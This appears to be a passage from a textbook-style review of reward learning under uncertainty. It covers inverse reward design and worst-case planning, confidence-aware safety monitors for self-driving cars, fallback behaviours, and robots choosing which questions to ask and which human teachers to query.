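The learners that Ghosal and colleagues tested acted on the average of their posterior. A robot that does this plans exactly as if it were certain of the average reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead look for a plan that does reasonably well under every reward function that remains plausible.

Their robot learns from a reward function that an engineer wrote, which it treats as evidence of what the engineer wants. The engineer expects the robot to meet grass and dirt, and doesn't think of lava. The robot assumes that

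P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(beta × average true reward that the written one earns in training)

Here beta measures how good the engineer is at writing reward functions. The training map had no lava, so any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The posterior therefore includes reward functions that make lava terrible. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and picks the path with the best worst-case score across the sample.

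The researchers tested this on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had an indicator for each type of terrain. In a harder version, it had no indicator for lava and received only 50 numbers for each square. It still mostly avoided lava when the engineer's reward depended directly on those numbers, but did much worse when the reward depended on the output of a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labeled it as the target.

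Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Another problem is that finding a worst case requires a baseline for comparison. Suppose a delivery robot can drive or wait, and considers two reward functions. Driving is worth 3 more than waiting under the first and 1 less under the second.

| Score that counts as zero | Worst case for driving | Worst case for waiting | What the robot does |
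|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | −1 | 0 | Waits |
| Driving | 0 | −3 | Drives |

With two options, the robot always picks the one that counts as zero unless the other is better under every reward function it considers, no matter how likely each function is. For example, if the first reward function has a probability of 99%, driving gets 2.96 more reward than waiting on average, but a robot that counts waiting as zero still waits.

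The researchers tried several reference points. If the robot's starting position counts as zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If its behavior in training is the reference, it tends to repeat that behavior. Using the training behavior worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. Neither choice is neutral. Staying still, for example, is dangerous for a car on a railway crossing.

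*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a design in which the AI prefers actions whose rewards vary little across the plausible reward functions. Low variation alone isn't enough, because an action can be equally bad under all of them.

Cautious planning also depends on the learner's beliefs, because a planner can't guard against a possibility that the learner has almost ruled out. After the single mistaken choice, a robot that assumes a beta of 5 and draws ten reward functions from its posterior has only a 6% chance of including the true one. If it averages over betas of 0.5 and 5, the chance is 88%. Drawing more samples would help the first robot, but it would also add more improbable reward functions, and so more reasons to do nothing.

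### When a person does something the model rules out

Freedman and colleagues say that a robot should revert to a safe baseline policy if a person does something that wasn't on its list of the person's options. This check takes little computation, but it misses all the harmful cases in their study, because in each of them the person's choice was on the list.

The novice who spills 75% of the coffee is one such case. Before the demonstration, a robot that assumes all five paths were possible gives this one a probability of 11%, which is not unusually low for one path in five. It then concludes that the novice probably wanted a spill. A robot that lists every physically possible path will never see a choice it considers impossible, so following the advice to use a long list disables the check. Building the list around the demonstration also disables it.

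A more sensitive check flags behaviour that is improbable rather than impossible. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a self-driving car merging near a human driver. A safety monitor takes control from the car's planner when a collision is close to becoming unavoidable. The strictest monitor guards against anything the other driver could physically do, so it often intervenes needlessly.

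The new monitor considers betas of 0.1, 1 and 20, and whether the driver tends to lead or to yield. It averages over these to predict what the driver will do, and guards against every manoeuvre with a predicted probability above 0.001. If the model fits the driver's behaviour poorly, the lowest beta gains weight, almost any manoeuvre becomes plausible, and the monitor again guards against nearly everything. The table shows how often each monitor took control in a simulated roundabout.

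| Simulated driver | Strictest monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as the model predicts | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Does so with some noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Ignores the robot car | 42.1 | 41.7 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision, but with only 20 encounters per type of driver, a monitor with a true collision rate of 10% would have had none about one time in eight. When the researchers removed beta, so that the monitor always relied on its model, the robot car collided with drivers who ignored it in 25% of encounters. When they kept beta but used a model in which drivers never respond to the robot car, there were no collisions, but the monitor took control at a rate of 24.7 even with cooperative drivers, about as often as the strictest monitor. A fallback can therefore prevent collisions even when the model is bad, but the robot then rarely uses its own plan.

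Averaging alone may not catch the problem in time. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) describes a robot that expects a pedestrian to head for one of two places, when the pedestrian is walking to a point midway between them. A predictor that relies on exact probabilities gives too little weight to the pedestrian walking straight ahead, and the robot collides with them. The paper's method uses the model only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones, then treats all the likely ones as possible. This avoided the collision, but the model must still classify the person's real action as likely.

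A robot also needs fallbacks for when it can't find a safe action. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists four steps the robot can take: brake, retrace its path to the last point where it had a safe action, search again more widely, and call a human operator. The paper also recommends that developers report how often robots use these fallbacks, because a robot that stays safe by constantly stopping is of little use.

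### Asking about what the teaching left out

A robot that is unsure what someone wants can often ask. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people find it easier to judge behaviour than to demonstrate it, and can judge it without being good at the task themselves. Answering takes people's time, so the robot has to choose its questions well.

Merker, Walker and Bobu study this choice in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their robot starts with demonstrations from someone who paid attention to only part of the task. It uses their earlier method to sort the features of the task into three groups and treats each differently:

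- For features the person taught well, it keeps what it learned.
- For relevant features the person neglected, it discards what it learned and starts again with no opinion.
- For features that are probably irrelevant, it assumes a weight close to zero.

The robot then shows the person two paths at a time and asks which is better, choosing the pair it expects to learn the most from. Because it is now most uncertain about the neglected features, it mainly picks paths that differ in those features. It can also tell the person which features to focus on.

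In simulations, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then carried a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. The new method earned 13.0% more reward after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten, than a standard method that takes the demonstrations at face value. The largest gain, an atypical 30.8%, came after four questions in one of the 20 set-ups.

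The researchers also tested the method with 12 people, who each answered ten questions per task in two tasks under four conditions. Discarding the misleading lessons improved the reward the robot recovered, as did telling people what to focus on (p < 0.001 for each), and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002). But the researchers told participants what to want and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't test what happens when the robot misidentifies those features. In the simulations, a robot that wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected discarded good information and needed extra questions to recover it.

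Explanations also have drawbacks. When the robot asks someone to focus on the distance to a person, it assumes a beta of 0 for every other feature, which means it treats the answer as independent of them. One participant said they liked balancing the features themselves. If someone like that rejects a path because it passes too close to the laptop, the robot will attribute the answer to the distance from the person. If people follow the instruction, their answers contain no information about how to trade one feature off against another. In the simulations with a single neglected feature, the reward rose over the first few explained questions and then declined.

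### Whom to ask, and when to stop asking

A system with several teachers can also choose which one to ask. Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 people, with betas from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants. Their learner began by asking the most reliable people, who could best tell it which features were good or bad. As it became more confident, it asked less reliable people, whose occasional mistakes revealed how much each feature mattered.

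*Active teacher selection for reward learning* also accounts for the time spent asking. In one of its simulations, a system recommends conferences to a student who wants to read relevant papers. Each day it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors, whose betas are 0, 0.01 and 50, to compare two types of paper. A system that planned ahead, asking only when the answer seemed worth giving up a day's recommendation, earned more reward over 1,000 days than systems that asked for a fixed period and then stopped. When the system that planned ahead couldn't choose which professor to ask, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

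Asking a teacher doesn't always raise the system's score within the time available. In a second simulation, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests with different prices and accuracies, and the system had to find the better of two vaccines while keeping infections low. A system that vaccinated at random and never paid for a test scored slightly higher than the one that planned its tests, but it never found out which vaccine worked better.

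The designer still has to estimate each teacher's beta. In 100 simulations with true betas of 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is usually small enough to tell the two teachers apart, but far too large to measure a beta of 0.01.

The method also assumes that all teachers want the same thing, so it treats disagreement as error. The paper notes that in some well-known language-model projects, raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If some of that disagreement reflects different values, a system that estimates reliability from agreement would learn to stop asking the minority. The paper also warns that estimates of beta may correlate with education, seniority or cultural background, and recommends auditing them for bias.

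### What an answer can settle

A robot has to interpret an answer with the same kind of model it uses for any other choice. Suppose it has seen the mistaken choice of B, can ask the person once more to choose between A and B, and will earn 1 point if it then provides the better option. If it assumes a beta of 5 for both the original choice and the answer, asking can't raise its expected score. An answer of B would confirm its belief that B is better, and an answer of A would only restore even odds, so in neither case would it expect to gain by switching to A.

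Now suppose the robot assumes a beta of 0.5 for the original choice, because the person was in a hurry, and a beta of 5 for the person's answer to its question. It calculates a 62% chance of being right without asking and a 99% chance if it asks and follows the answer, so the question is worth up to 0.37 points. But if the person answers as carelessly as they chose, the robot will still be right only 62% of the time, even though it calculates a chance of about 99%.

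Asking a person the same question again would expose random mistakes, because the answers would start to conflict, but it wouldn't expose a consistent mistake. For example, a reviewer who can't see the security flaw in a program will probably give the same answer each time an AI asks which of two programs is better.
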